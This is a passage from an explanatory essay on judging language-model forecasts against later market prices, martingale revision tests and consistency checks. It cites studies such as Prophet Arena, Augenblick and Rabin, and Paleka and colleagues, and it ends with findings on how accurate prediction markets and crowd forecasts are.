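The same formula describes a trade in the cross between a scoring rule and a betting market that *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposes. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and receives the new report's score minus the previous report's score. Repeating the last report pays nothing. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last reports, however many people took part.

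Hanson shows that this arrangement is equivalent to an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell contracts and adjusts its price after each trade. With the Brier score, moving the probability from q0 to p is the same as buying 2d contracts while the price climbs steadily from q0 to p. A trader who moves the treaty's probability from 0.60 to 0.70 buys 0.2 contracts at an average price of 65 cents per contract, for 13 cents in total. If the trader sells them on 1 June at 75 cents per contract, they bring in 15 cents. The profit of 2 cents, or 0.02, equals the model's gain.

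This also explains the halfway condition. The average purchase price lies midway between q0 and p, so the trader breaks even when the later price reaches that midpoint.

The calculation assumes that other traders will buy the whole position at 75 cents. Selling it back to the market maker would gradually push the price down to 65 cents and leave a profit of only 1 cent. The June gain is a provisional version of the trader's payment, which in Hanson's design depends on the outcome. The trader would gain 7 cents if the treaty enters into force and lose 13 cents if it does not.

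Hanson prefers the logarithmic rule because, under it, a bet on event A given event B leaves the probability of B unchanged. Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market also uses the logarithmic rule.

### Regressing the move on the disagreement

A negative gain does not mean that a model's forecasts are worthless. The model might usually disagree with the market in the right direction but go too far. To check, an evaluator can collect many questions and fit a line that predicts the price's move from the model's disagreement:

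m = a + b·d + error.

A slope b of 0 means that the disagreements don't help predict where the price will go. If prices have no general drift, a slope of 1 means that the price moves all the way to the forecast on average, and a slope between 0 and 1 means that it moves part of the way. With a slope of 0.3, for example, when the model is ten points above the market, the price later rises by three points on average. A negative slope means that prices tend to move away from the model.

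If prices have no general drift (a = 0), the slope b is also the best weight to give the model when blending it with the market. A blend that gives the model weight w forecasts q0 + w·d, and its average squared distance from the later price is smallest when w = b. With a slope of 0.3, the best blended forecast for the treaty on 2 March would have been 0.63.

The model's average gain is (2b − 1) times the average of d², and the best blend's average gain is b² times the average of d². The table below gives both for a model whose typical disagreement is ten percentage points.

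| Slope | Average gain of the model alone | Average gain of the best blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.0040 | +0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.0025 |
| 1 | +0.0100 | +0.0100 |

A model with a slope of 0.3 is less accurate than the price, but blending the two gives a more accurate forecast than the price alone. The evaluator should estimate the model's weight in the blend on one set of questions and test the blend on another, because fitting the weight to the test questions will make the model look more useful than it is.

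As with distance scores, scoring against later prices takes far fewer questions than scoring against outcomes. Suppose the model typically disagrees with the market by ten percentage points, and the part of the price's move that the model doesn't predict has a standard deviation of ten points. A slope of 0.3 would then be two standard errors from zero after about 45 independent questions. If we used outcomes instead, and the events happened about 70% of the time, the same slope would need more than 900 questions to reach that threshold.

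### Testing whether the forecast adds to the price

A slope estimated from price moves can detect only information that traders later take in. The expert who could tell apart two kinds of treaty that the market never distinguished would have a slope of 0 against later prices and 1 against outcomes. Conversely, a model that predicts traders' enthusiasms well would have a positive slope against later prices, even if those enthusiasms were unrelated to outcomes.

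Once questions resolve, the evaluator can replace m with Y − q0 and run the regression again. The slope now measures whether the model's disagreement with the market predicts the market's error. Because the outcome is 0 or 1, analysts often use a logistic regression instead, which predicts the log-odds of the event from the log-odds of the price and of the forecast. The log-odds of a probability t are ln(t / (1 − t)). Forecasters call this an encompassing test. If the forecast still improves the prediction when the price is included, it contains information that the price does not.

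Vaticinus Research found that the coefficient on the forecast is too noisy to rank individual models. They split the questions in half at random, ranked the models on each half, and compared the two rankings, repeating this 25 times. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.22 when models were ranked by the coefficient and 0.87 when they were ranked by Brier score. The coefficient is noisy partly because a model's forecasts are often similar to the price, which makes it hard to separate their contributions in the regression.

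The preprint therefore measures how much the regression's average logarithmic score per question improves when the forecast is added to the price. Even a useless forecast improves the fit a little, because the regression also fits chance patterns in the data. The expected improvement from chance alone is about 1/(2N) for N questions, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus Research subtracted this amount before comparing forecasters who had answered different numbers of questions.

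After the correction, frontier language models improved on the price by an average of 0.0012 between July 2024 and May 2026, and newer models did no better than older ones. The 23 superforecasters in the one round with published human forecasts improved on it by 0.091. For scale, raising a probability from 0.70 to 0.77 for an event that then happens improves the logarithmic score by 0.095, and raising it from 0.70 to 0.701 improves the score by 0.0014.

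The human forecasters had answered different questions from the models, so Vaticinus Research also compared both groups on the same 56 questions. The humans' improvement was 0.084 and the models' was −0.003. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.004 to 0.177, which barely excludes zero. The finding that the models add almost nothing is much better supported, but it comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, by a developer of forecasting systems. It also describes an average over many models and prompts. Outside teams' systems, many of which search for evidence and use other tools, had a higher average of 0.0040, although one good round accounted for most of that.

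For individual models, the improvement in fit was even less reliable than the coefficient, with a correlation of 0.09 between halves. An evaluator can use the improvement to test whether a large group of forecasts adds information to the market price, but not to decide which of two similar models adds more.

### Closing line value

Sports bettors use a similar measure called closing line value. Bookmakers publish odds days or hours before a game and adjust them until it starts. The final odds are called the closing line. A bet at odds of 2.10 returns $2.10 for each dollar staked if it wins. If the closing line is 2.00, the bettor's odds were 5% better, so the closing line value is 5%. Many bettors consider a positive average better evidence of skill than a win-loss record, which depends heavily on luck.

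The argument assumes that closing odds are the most accurate, and some evidence supports this. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) found that the average closing odds across bookmakers gave a precise estimate of how often football results occurred. *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* (Miller and Rapach, 2013) compared three successive New York betting lines on American football games and found, using encompassing tests, that the lines gained information as the week went on. However, *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference between opening and closing lines. The line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of games, so there was little movement to learn from.

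In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, the economist Karl Whelan examined whether beating the closing line leads to profit, using odds on the winners of 3,670 American professional basketball games over three seasons. He collected quotes from several bookmakers at six times in the last 24 hours before each game, and used the median of the final quotes as the closing line. He then sorted the quotes into ten equal groups by closing line value and calculated what a bettor would have earned on each group.

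Bets with positive closing line value did better than those with negative closing line value, but three of the five positive groups did not make money. The second-best group, with an average closing line value of 5%, made a profit of 0.2%, and the top group made 11.4%.

The bookmaker's margin explains most of this. Bettors in this market lose about 4.5% on average. If the closing odds were accurate apart from that margin, a bet with 5% closing line value would return 1.05 × 0.955 = 1.003 dollars for each dollar staked, a profit of 0.3%, which is close to the 0.2% that Whelan found. A bettor would need a closing line value of about 4.7% to break even. Closing line value can therefore be good evidence that someone picks bets well, even when it is too small to earn them much profit.

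Bettors cannot use the groups as a strategy either, because nobody knows the closing odds when placing the bet. Among quotes taken a full day before the game, the best group earned 16% and the worst lost 25%.

In *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, Moskowitz raises a more basic doubt about closing prices. For 117,442 contracts on 59,592 games in four American sports, he calculated the return from the opening price to the closing price and the return from the closing price to the result. He then regressed the second return on the first. If closing prices reflect news correctly, the first return does not predict the second, and the slope is 0. If prices move for reasons unrelated to the result, the second return reverses the whole move on average, and the slope is −1.

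For bets on the winning margin and on total points, the slope was around −0.5, so about half of the average move before the game was a mistake. Moskowitz attributes this to overreaction, with bettors favoring teams that have done well recently. The slope was similar in games with heavy and light betting. The mistakes were too small to yield a profit after the bookmaker's charges, which helps explain why other bettors had not corrected them.

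A reversal of this size would undermine the gain as a measure of forecasting. Suppose a contract opens at 0.50, a model forecasts 0.60, and the price closes at 0.60, giving the model a gain of 0.01. If half of such moves are mistakes, these events happen only 55% of the time. Measured against outcomes, the model's average gain is then 0.10 × (2 × 0.05 − 0.10) = 0, so its forecasts are no more accurate than the opening price even though they match the closing price exactly.

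Whelan's figures suggest that closing odds on basketball winners were close to fair, while Moskowitz found overreaction in basketball too, using data that end in 2013. The market may have improved since then, and the two analyses measure different things. Before scoring forecasts against later prices, an evaluator should run Moskowitz's regression on resolved questions from the same market.

### Trading returns

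Another way to measure a model's advantage over the market is to simulate trading on its forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) does this in Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi contracts. Every model receives the same news reports and current market prices, and the benchmark records its probabilities. The simulated trader then spends $1 on each contract. It buys Yes if the model's probability divided by the Yes price is at least as high as the corresponding ratio for No, and otherwise buys No. A winning bet returns $1 divided by the price in dollars, so a bet at 25 cents returns $4, while a losing bet returns nothing. An average return of $1 breaks even.

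By October 2025 the benchmark had 1,367 resolved events, about three quarters of them in sports. The table shows six of the benchmark's 24 entries, with ranks in brackets. Calibration error here is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency over ten bins.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 (6) |
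| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 (2) |

No model broke even. GPT-4o ranked sixteenth by Brier score but second by return, and Grok 4 sixth by Brier score but twenty-first by return.

Brier score and return can differ because the simulated trader's bet does not depend on how far the forecast is from the price. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.60 and a price of 0.50. One model forecasts 0.45 and another forecasts 0.90. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33, but a trader following it buys No and loses 20 cents per dollar on average. The second forecast is much too high, but a trader following it buys Yes and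 earns 20 cents per dollar on average. Scored against the outcome, the expected gain over the price is negative for both models, at −0.0125 for the first and −0.08 for the second.

A constant base-rate forecast is calibrated but gives a trader little help in choosing between contracts. A forecaster who always says 0 or 1 can have a much better Brier score, but is dangerous to follow for anyone who sizes bets by confidence, because a single mistake could lose the whole stake.

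Much of the disagreement between scores and returns comes from the all-or-nothing staking rule. Yang and colleagues also work out the best bet for a cautious trader with logarithmic utility, who divides each dollar between Yes and No in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the event happens, the dollar becomes p/q0. The logarithm of that amount is ln p − ln q0, which is the model's improvement over the price in logarithmic score. Ranking models on the same questions by this trader's utility would therefore give the same order as ranking them by logarithmic score.

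Chance also affects how the models rank by return. A dollar spent on a 5-cent contract returns either $20 or nothing, so a few such bets can determine a model's average. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return runs from 0.889 to 1.075 and overlaps the interval for Grok 4, which ranks twenty places lower. Yang and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by its standard deviation. On that measure, o3 ranks first and Claude Opus 4.1 fourteenth.

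Copying the price also has no natural zero under this rule, because a forecast equal to the price is a tie, which the rule as written breaks by buying Yes. The market's return of 0.899 therefore seems to be the return from buying Yes every time, and is weak evidence about the quality of the price.

### When price moves mislead

All measures that use a later price assume that the forecast did not cause the move. Suppose the model's developer publishes the 0.70 forecast on 2 March, and traders who trust the model push the price from 0.60 to 0.66. The model has a gain of 0.002 even if its forecast was worthless. A trader who uses the forecast in an otherwise empty market can push the price to 0.70, and the position then has a paper profit of d², or 0.01. Hanson's rule does not reward this because it pays on the outcome.

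An evaluator can keep forecasts sealed until after recording the later price. That does not help if traders privately consult the same model, or another one trained on similar data, and trade on its answer a day later. The model would then seem to predict a price move that its own answers, or similar ones, had caused. The evaluator can detect this by comparing prices with outcomes, because a price move with no information behind it should reverse on average by the time questions resolve.

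Thin markets create apparent gains in a different way. Suppose a rarely traded contract is worth 60 cents, with buyers offering 55 and sellers asking 65. The last recorded trade will be at 55 if a seller accepted a buyer's offer, or at 65 if a buyer paid the asking price. A model that always forecasts 0.60 differs from the last price by five points each time, and the next recorded price moves five points toward the forecast on average. The regression slope is 1 and the average gain is 0.0025, but no trader could profit, because buying costs 65 cents and selling brings in 55.

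Using the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell removes the effect in this example. More generally, an error in q0 enters both d and m and pushes the slope upwards, so it is safer to average several quotes or leave out contracts with little trading. Vaticinus Research warns that forecasters who can choose their questions may answer only those where the price looks wrong. A fixed set of questions prevents that.

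The timing of q0 matters for a similar reason. If the evaluator records the price in the morning and the model searches the news in the afternoon, the model may get credit for reading a headline that traders have already seen. In Prophet Arena, some leading models beat the market well before resolution, but prices reflected late news faster and became more accurate in the final hours. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts made within three hours of resolution.

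A large number of contracts may provide much less evidence than it seems to, because contracts on the same event tend to win or lose together. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events include 72,136 contracts, or about 53 per event. If all events were the same size and the results of any two contracts within an event had a correlation of 0.1, the 72,136 contracts would provide as much evidence as about 11,700 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that number would fall to about 2,700. Yang and colleagues weight each event equally in the Brier score, which stops the largest events from dominating the average.

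Testing more models on the same questions doesn't solve this either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On events after the models' training data ended, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62. So if several models beat the price in the same month, they may all have benefited from the same surprise.

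Repeated forecasts cause the same problem over time. If a model forecasts the treaty every day and the evaluator scores each forecast against the price 90 days later, consecutive scores share 89 days of price movements. To estimate the uncertainty in an average gain or a slope, the evaluator should resample whole events, with all their contracts and dates, and group events that depend on the same news.

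## What a model's own revisions and consistency reveal

An evaluator can ask the model the same question every week and track its answers instead of the price after a forecast. Some patterns in those answers reveal avoidable mistakes before anyone knows the outcome.

The committee has a 75% chance of voting in favour of the treaty. If the model would forecast 0.90 after approval and 0.10 after rejection, its forecast before the vote should be 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. A forecast of 0.60 in March would therefore rise by ten points on average after the vote in May, so the model should raise it to 0.70 at once.

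In general, if p is today's forecast and p′ is the next one, a rational forecaster satisfies

E[p′ | everything known today] = p.

A sequence of estimates is a martingale if the expected value of the next estimate, given what is known now, equals the current estimate. The size of the next revision may be predictable, for example when a committee is due to vote in May, but upward and downward revisions must still balance on average.

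A steady rise on a single question doesn't violate this. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who wins an election unless he commits a gaffe. His chances rise slightly with each day that passes without a gaffe and drop to zero after one, so they only rise in a campaign he wins. Across many questions, though, the drops have to balance the rises. If a rational forecaster starts at 0.70 on a hundred such questions, about 74 should reach 0.95 and the rest should drop to zero. If all hundred reach 0.95, the forecasts started too low.

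### Early and late agreement

In the invented figures below, two models end at the 1 June price of 0.75. The early model's forecast always equals the price a week later, and the late model's equals the price a week earlier.

| Date | Market price | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 11 May | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 18 May | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 25 May | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
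| 1 June | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Comparing only the last forecasts with the last price shows no difference between the models. Over all five dates, the average squared distance from 0.75 is 0.001 for the early model, 0.010 for the late model and 0.0055 for the market itself, so the late model did worse than a forecaster who copied the price every Monday.

The late model's revisions were also predictable from the market price. On 11 May it was ten points below the market, and a week later it rose by ten points. On 25 May it was five points above the market, and then it fell by five. To test for this, the evaluator can regress the model's next revision on the current price minus the current forecast. The slope is 1 for the late model, but it should be 0 for a rational forecaster who can see the price, because the forecast would already reflect the information in the price.

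The late model's own forecast history would not show that it lags the market. Its forecasts are the market's prices from a week earlier, so if the prices form a martingale, the forecasts do too when judged only against their own past. Augenblick and Rabin similarly point out that a forecaster who misses some of the news still holds beliefs that are rational for someone who never received it.

A model that adjusts gradually is easier to detect. Suppose the price jumps from 0.60 to 0.80 and stays there, and the model closes half the remaining gap each week. Its forecasts run 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.775, so each rise predicts another. Tests for this pattern go back to Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), which argued that a forecast's revisions should be uncorrelated with its past revisions. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a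 positive correlation in 50 of them. The forecasters apparently spread their reactions to news over several revisions.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a forecaster's probabilities move with how much the forecaster's uncertainty falls. They measure movement by adding up the squared revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster,

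expected sum of (p′ − p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p).

The proof is one line of algebra. For a single revision from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero because the average of p′ is p.

The uncertainty about the treaty starts at 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and ends at zero when the question resolves, so the total movement should average 0.21. If the model revises its forecast once after the vote and once at resolution, there are four possible histories.

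| Committee | Treaty | Probability | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Enters into force | 0.675 | 0.05 |
| Approves | Fails | 0.075 | 0.85 |
| Rejects | Fails | 0.225 | 0.37 |
| Rejects | Enters into force | 0.025 | 1.17 |

The average is 0.21, but no single history comes very close to it, so a test needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin show that one question can provide strong evidence of too much movement but never of too little, because a rational forecaster in the gaffe example often becomes certain after only tiny revisions.

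Too much movement means forecasts tend to drift back towards 0.5. A model that jumps from 0.70 to 0.95 on every favourable headline and returns to 0.70 a week later adds 0.125 to its movement each time and ends up no more certain. Overreacting to news and forgetting earlier evidence both produce this pattern. Too little movement means forecasts tend to drift away from 0.5, so the forecaster becomes confident without the setbacks a rational one would sometimes have. Underreacting to news can cause this, as can reading new evidence as support for an existing view.

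When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. That figure includes the outcome as the last step of each sequence, and without it the excess was 32%. People who moved too much in one half of the year tended to do so in the other half as well. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm for updating each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little.

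Random variation in a language model's answers also looks like excess movement. If the answers vary from run to run with variance σ², each revision adds 2σ² of movement on average. With a standard deviation of five percentage points, that is 0.005 per revision, so about 43 weekly forecasts between March and December would add roughly 0.21, doubling the treaty's expected total. Averaging 25 runs each week would cut the addition to less than 0.01. The evaluator should choose between the single-run and averaged figures based on how people will use the model, because someone who asks only once gets the noise along with the forecast.

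### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the martingale property to the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and assigns a belief between 0 and 1 at each step. The researchers then fit

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the reasoning pushes the model further in the direction it already leaned. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

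They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and from an academic conference whose papers the models had to accept or reject. Each model worked with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to stick to its prior view. It either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself.

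When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the forum's questions. At 0.037, a belief that starts at 0.80 gains about two percentage points per step relative to one that starts at 0.30. With debate, 12 of the 18 scores on forecasting questions were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

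He and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy once outcomes were available. On forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. But the models were weak forecasters, so the correlation is limited evidence about stronger ones. For models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, which is the score for answering 50% every time, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a link with accuracy on the conference papers, and suggest this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy.

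The prompt results are another reason for doubt. Telling models to stick to their prior view should have made the score much higher, but the average was 0.082 with that prompt and 0.075 with none, a difference well within the margin of error. All three negative scores for models reasoning alone occurred with that prompt.

Errors in measuring beliefs also affect the score. If the judge reads the prior belief as five points too high, the change in belief comes out five points too low, which pushes the slope down. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for this in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. For example, if true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and the judge's independent errors have a standard deviation of 5, a perfectly rational reasoner would score about −0.04. Such errors can't explain He and colleagues' positive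 scores, and may hide some entrenchment. A different measurement error might explain the positive scores, because written reasoning often opens with points on both sides and closes with a verdict, and a judge could mistake the firmer language for a stronger belief.

A model can also score zero without updating rationally. For example, a model that raised every belief by five points would score zero, because the constant in the regression absorbs a uniform shift.

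### Revisions after new evidence

He and colleagues studied reasoning without new outside evidence. Akke and colleagues instead asked five models to choose batches of experiments from seven chemistry and biology datasets, and gave them new data at each step. After correcting for noise, they found too much movement and a negative Martingale Score for every model, with the largest swings after the first batch of results. The models overreacted to the data instead of staying too close to their earlier views. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also found overreaction when it had the model Qwen3-32B forecast artificial time series and compared each revision with the error that followed. Upward revisions tended to leave the forecast too high.

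News about real events seems to have the opposite effect, at least on small models. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items and compared models' revisions with the crowd's over the same period. The models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, revised their forecasts much less than the crowd did. Their smaller revisions are weaker evidence of underreaction than they appear, because a forecaster with less information should usually move less, and each model saw only the title and headline of one article, while the crowd could read everything published since the question opened.

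A model can revise its forecasts too little in one setting and too much in another, so an evaluator who wants to know how it revises treaty forecasts should test it on treaty forecasts.

### Consistency across questions

Revisions take weeks to collect, but an evaluator can run a related test in one day. In March, the evaluator can ask the model how likely the treaty is to enter into force, how likely the committee is to approve it, and how likely the treaty is to enter into force given approval and given rejection. The answers should satisfy the same equation as before, 0.70 = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10. This is one of ten checks that Paleka and colleagues describe in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

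Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to the treaty entering into force and 0.40 to its failing. If the model bought contracts at those prices, a trader could sell it one of each for $1.10 and would owe only $1 whatever happened. The paper uses Hanson's logarithmic market maker, whose prices change with each trade, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. The trader does best by moving the two probabilities to about 0.65 and 0.35, which guarantees a profit of 0.011. The paper counts a violation as a failure if this profit is above 0.01, roughly the profit from forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its opposite. The same ten-point discrepancy gives a larger profit near certainty, such as 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01.

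The researchers tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and on 1,000 questions generated from news articles. All the outcomes were known, so they could correlate each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. In the table, P is the model's forecast, and a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The last column gives the result for a model that answers 50% to every question.

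| Check | Condition | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
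| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Expected evidence | P(A) equals its average over B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

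The correlation of 0.92 is high, but it is the highest of ten on one set of questions. Models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, which may explain part of the correlation. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on college-level questions from a general-knowledge exam, and got 0.55 and 0.38. The combined checks did only slightly better than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting. A second measure of violations, based on how far a set of forecasts is from what random sampling would produce, raised the combined correlations to 0.85 and 0.66.

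The correlation between consistency and accuracy also may not hold once someone tries to improve results on the checks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove arbitrage between related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and they did not become reliably more accurate.

### Consistency with and without accuracy

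Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both accuracy and consistency. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search for news, and generated questions related to each original question. They then fine-tuned a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and produce a revised set. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, the revised forecasts had a 9.3% lower Brier score, and consistency violations fell by 82% to 90%.

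This doesn't show that consistency produced the accuracy, because the fine-tuning also rewarded good Brier scores on real outcomes. The comparisons with other methods suggest that consistency and accuracy don't always go together.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
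| Language model without fine-tuning | +4.0% | −100% |

"Ordering" here means that an event can't be more likely than another event it implies. The last two methods removed every violation, but one made the forecasts only slightly more accurate and the other made them worse.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a candidate who has a 40% forecast of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% forecast of winning by at least five. Winning by at least five points implies winning by at least one, so at least one forecast is wrong. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the adjustment makes it worse, although the total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025. The contradiction alone doesn't show which forecast to change. Fine-tuning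 worked much less well when the researchers withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts.

### Why the checks cannot replace outcomes

Consistency checks can put a minimum on a model's error, but not a maximum. The treaty forecasts of 0.70 and 0.40 are inconsistent, and the nearest consistent pair is 0.65 and 0.35, so the forecasts' squared errors must add up to at least 0.005, whatever the true probabilities are.

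As the table of checks shows, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy passes several checks, but they expect that passing many different ones is hard without a consistent model of the world. A consistent model can still be wrong. Suppose a forecaster treats all basic events as independent tosses of a fair coin. It gives 0.50 to A, 0.50 to B given A, 0.25 to both and 0.75 to at least one, and it passes all ten checks. If only 30% of the basic events happen, its forecasts for them are 20 percentage points too high on average.

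Tests on revisions have the same limitation. A model that gives every treaty a 0.70 probability of entering into force and never revises it has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so it satisfies Augenblick and Rabin's identity until the questions resolve. If half the treaties then enter into force, the final jumps to 0 or 1 add 0.29 of movement on average, while uncertainty falls by only 0.21. The test detects the error only because the data now include the outcomes.

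An evaluator can therefore use these tests to reject a model early, or to find questions where its forecasts need work, but passing them doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. A model that copies prices from a busy market might pass most of the tests, because traders profit by removing arbitrage and predictable price moves. Its forecasts would be only as well calibrated as the prices.

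## How accurate crowd forecasts and market prices are

Nobody can check the treaty's June price in June, but researchers can check earlier prices on questions that have since resolved.

### One million resolved questions

In October 2026 Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University, published a study of crowd forecasts and market prices in PNAS. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), it covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, over ten years and twelve domains, made between a few hours and several years ahead. Dickerson had collected the records over several years. In the Globes interview *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Gilead describes checking them against the platforms as a central part of the work.

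Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the main finding in the abstract that Tabarrok (2026) reprints in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. NEWSru.co.il reports that calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts kept improving after that, but mostly through better discrimination between events that happened and events that didn't.

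The errors were concentrated in a few subjects. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. On security questions, according to Globes, events that the market gave a 75% chance happened only about 63% of the time. Gilead told the newspaper that forecasts of war were more accurate than forecasts of peace, and suspects that traders' hopes affect their judgement even with money at stake. If Gilead is right, the overestimated "conflict" events may be ceasefires and agreements more often than attacks.

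The average over a million questions mostly describes sport and economics, which made up 80% of them. It also measures only calibration, which Decker (2026) calls a weak standard in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* Decker compared Brier scores instead and found that market prices consistently beat every simple forecast he tried except sports betting odds. His analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. The PNAS team's claims became more cautious between versions. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract instead highlights the errors in "highly consequential areas".

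### Prices against other forecasts

Markets beat the alternatives on some subjects but not others. *Can prediction markets predict?* summarises Diercks, Katz and Wright's results for American economic data. Kalshi's forecasts were unbiased, and in the six months before interest-rate decisions they had smaller errors than futures contracts on the same rate. Kalshi's forecasts were somewhat better than the Bloomberg consensus of economists on headline inflation, but worse on core inflation and unemployment. Katz told Fortune (2026) that much of Kalshi's advantage comes from one Federal Reserve meeting in September 2024, so it may not last.

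Weather provides many more independent tests. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. After one hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast. But Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse than simple baselines on infectious disease. They note that traders choose to take part and typically lack expertise in epidemiology.

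A crowd forecast can be as good a reference as a market price, even when no money is involved. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the best polls of forecasters, combined with the best algorithms, were often at least as accurate as prediction markets.

DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a study of 2,500 markets in which Polymarket got 67% right, Kalshi 78% and PredictIt, a smaller exchange, 93%. These percentages are hard to interpret because an exchange that lists closer contests will get fewer right, even if its prices are just as good. For example, if a market is calibrated, events priced at 0.60 should fail to happen about 40% of the time.

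### Whether a price is a probability

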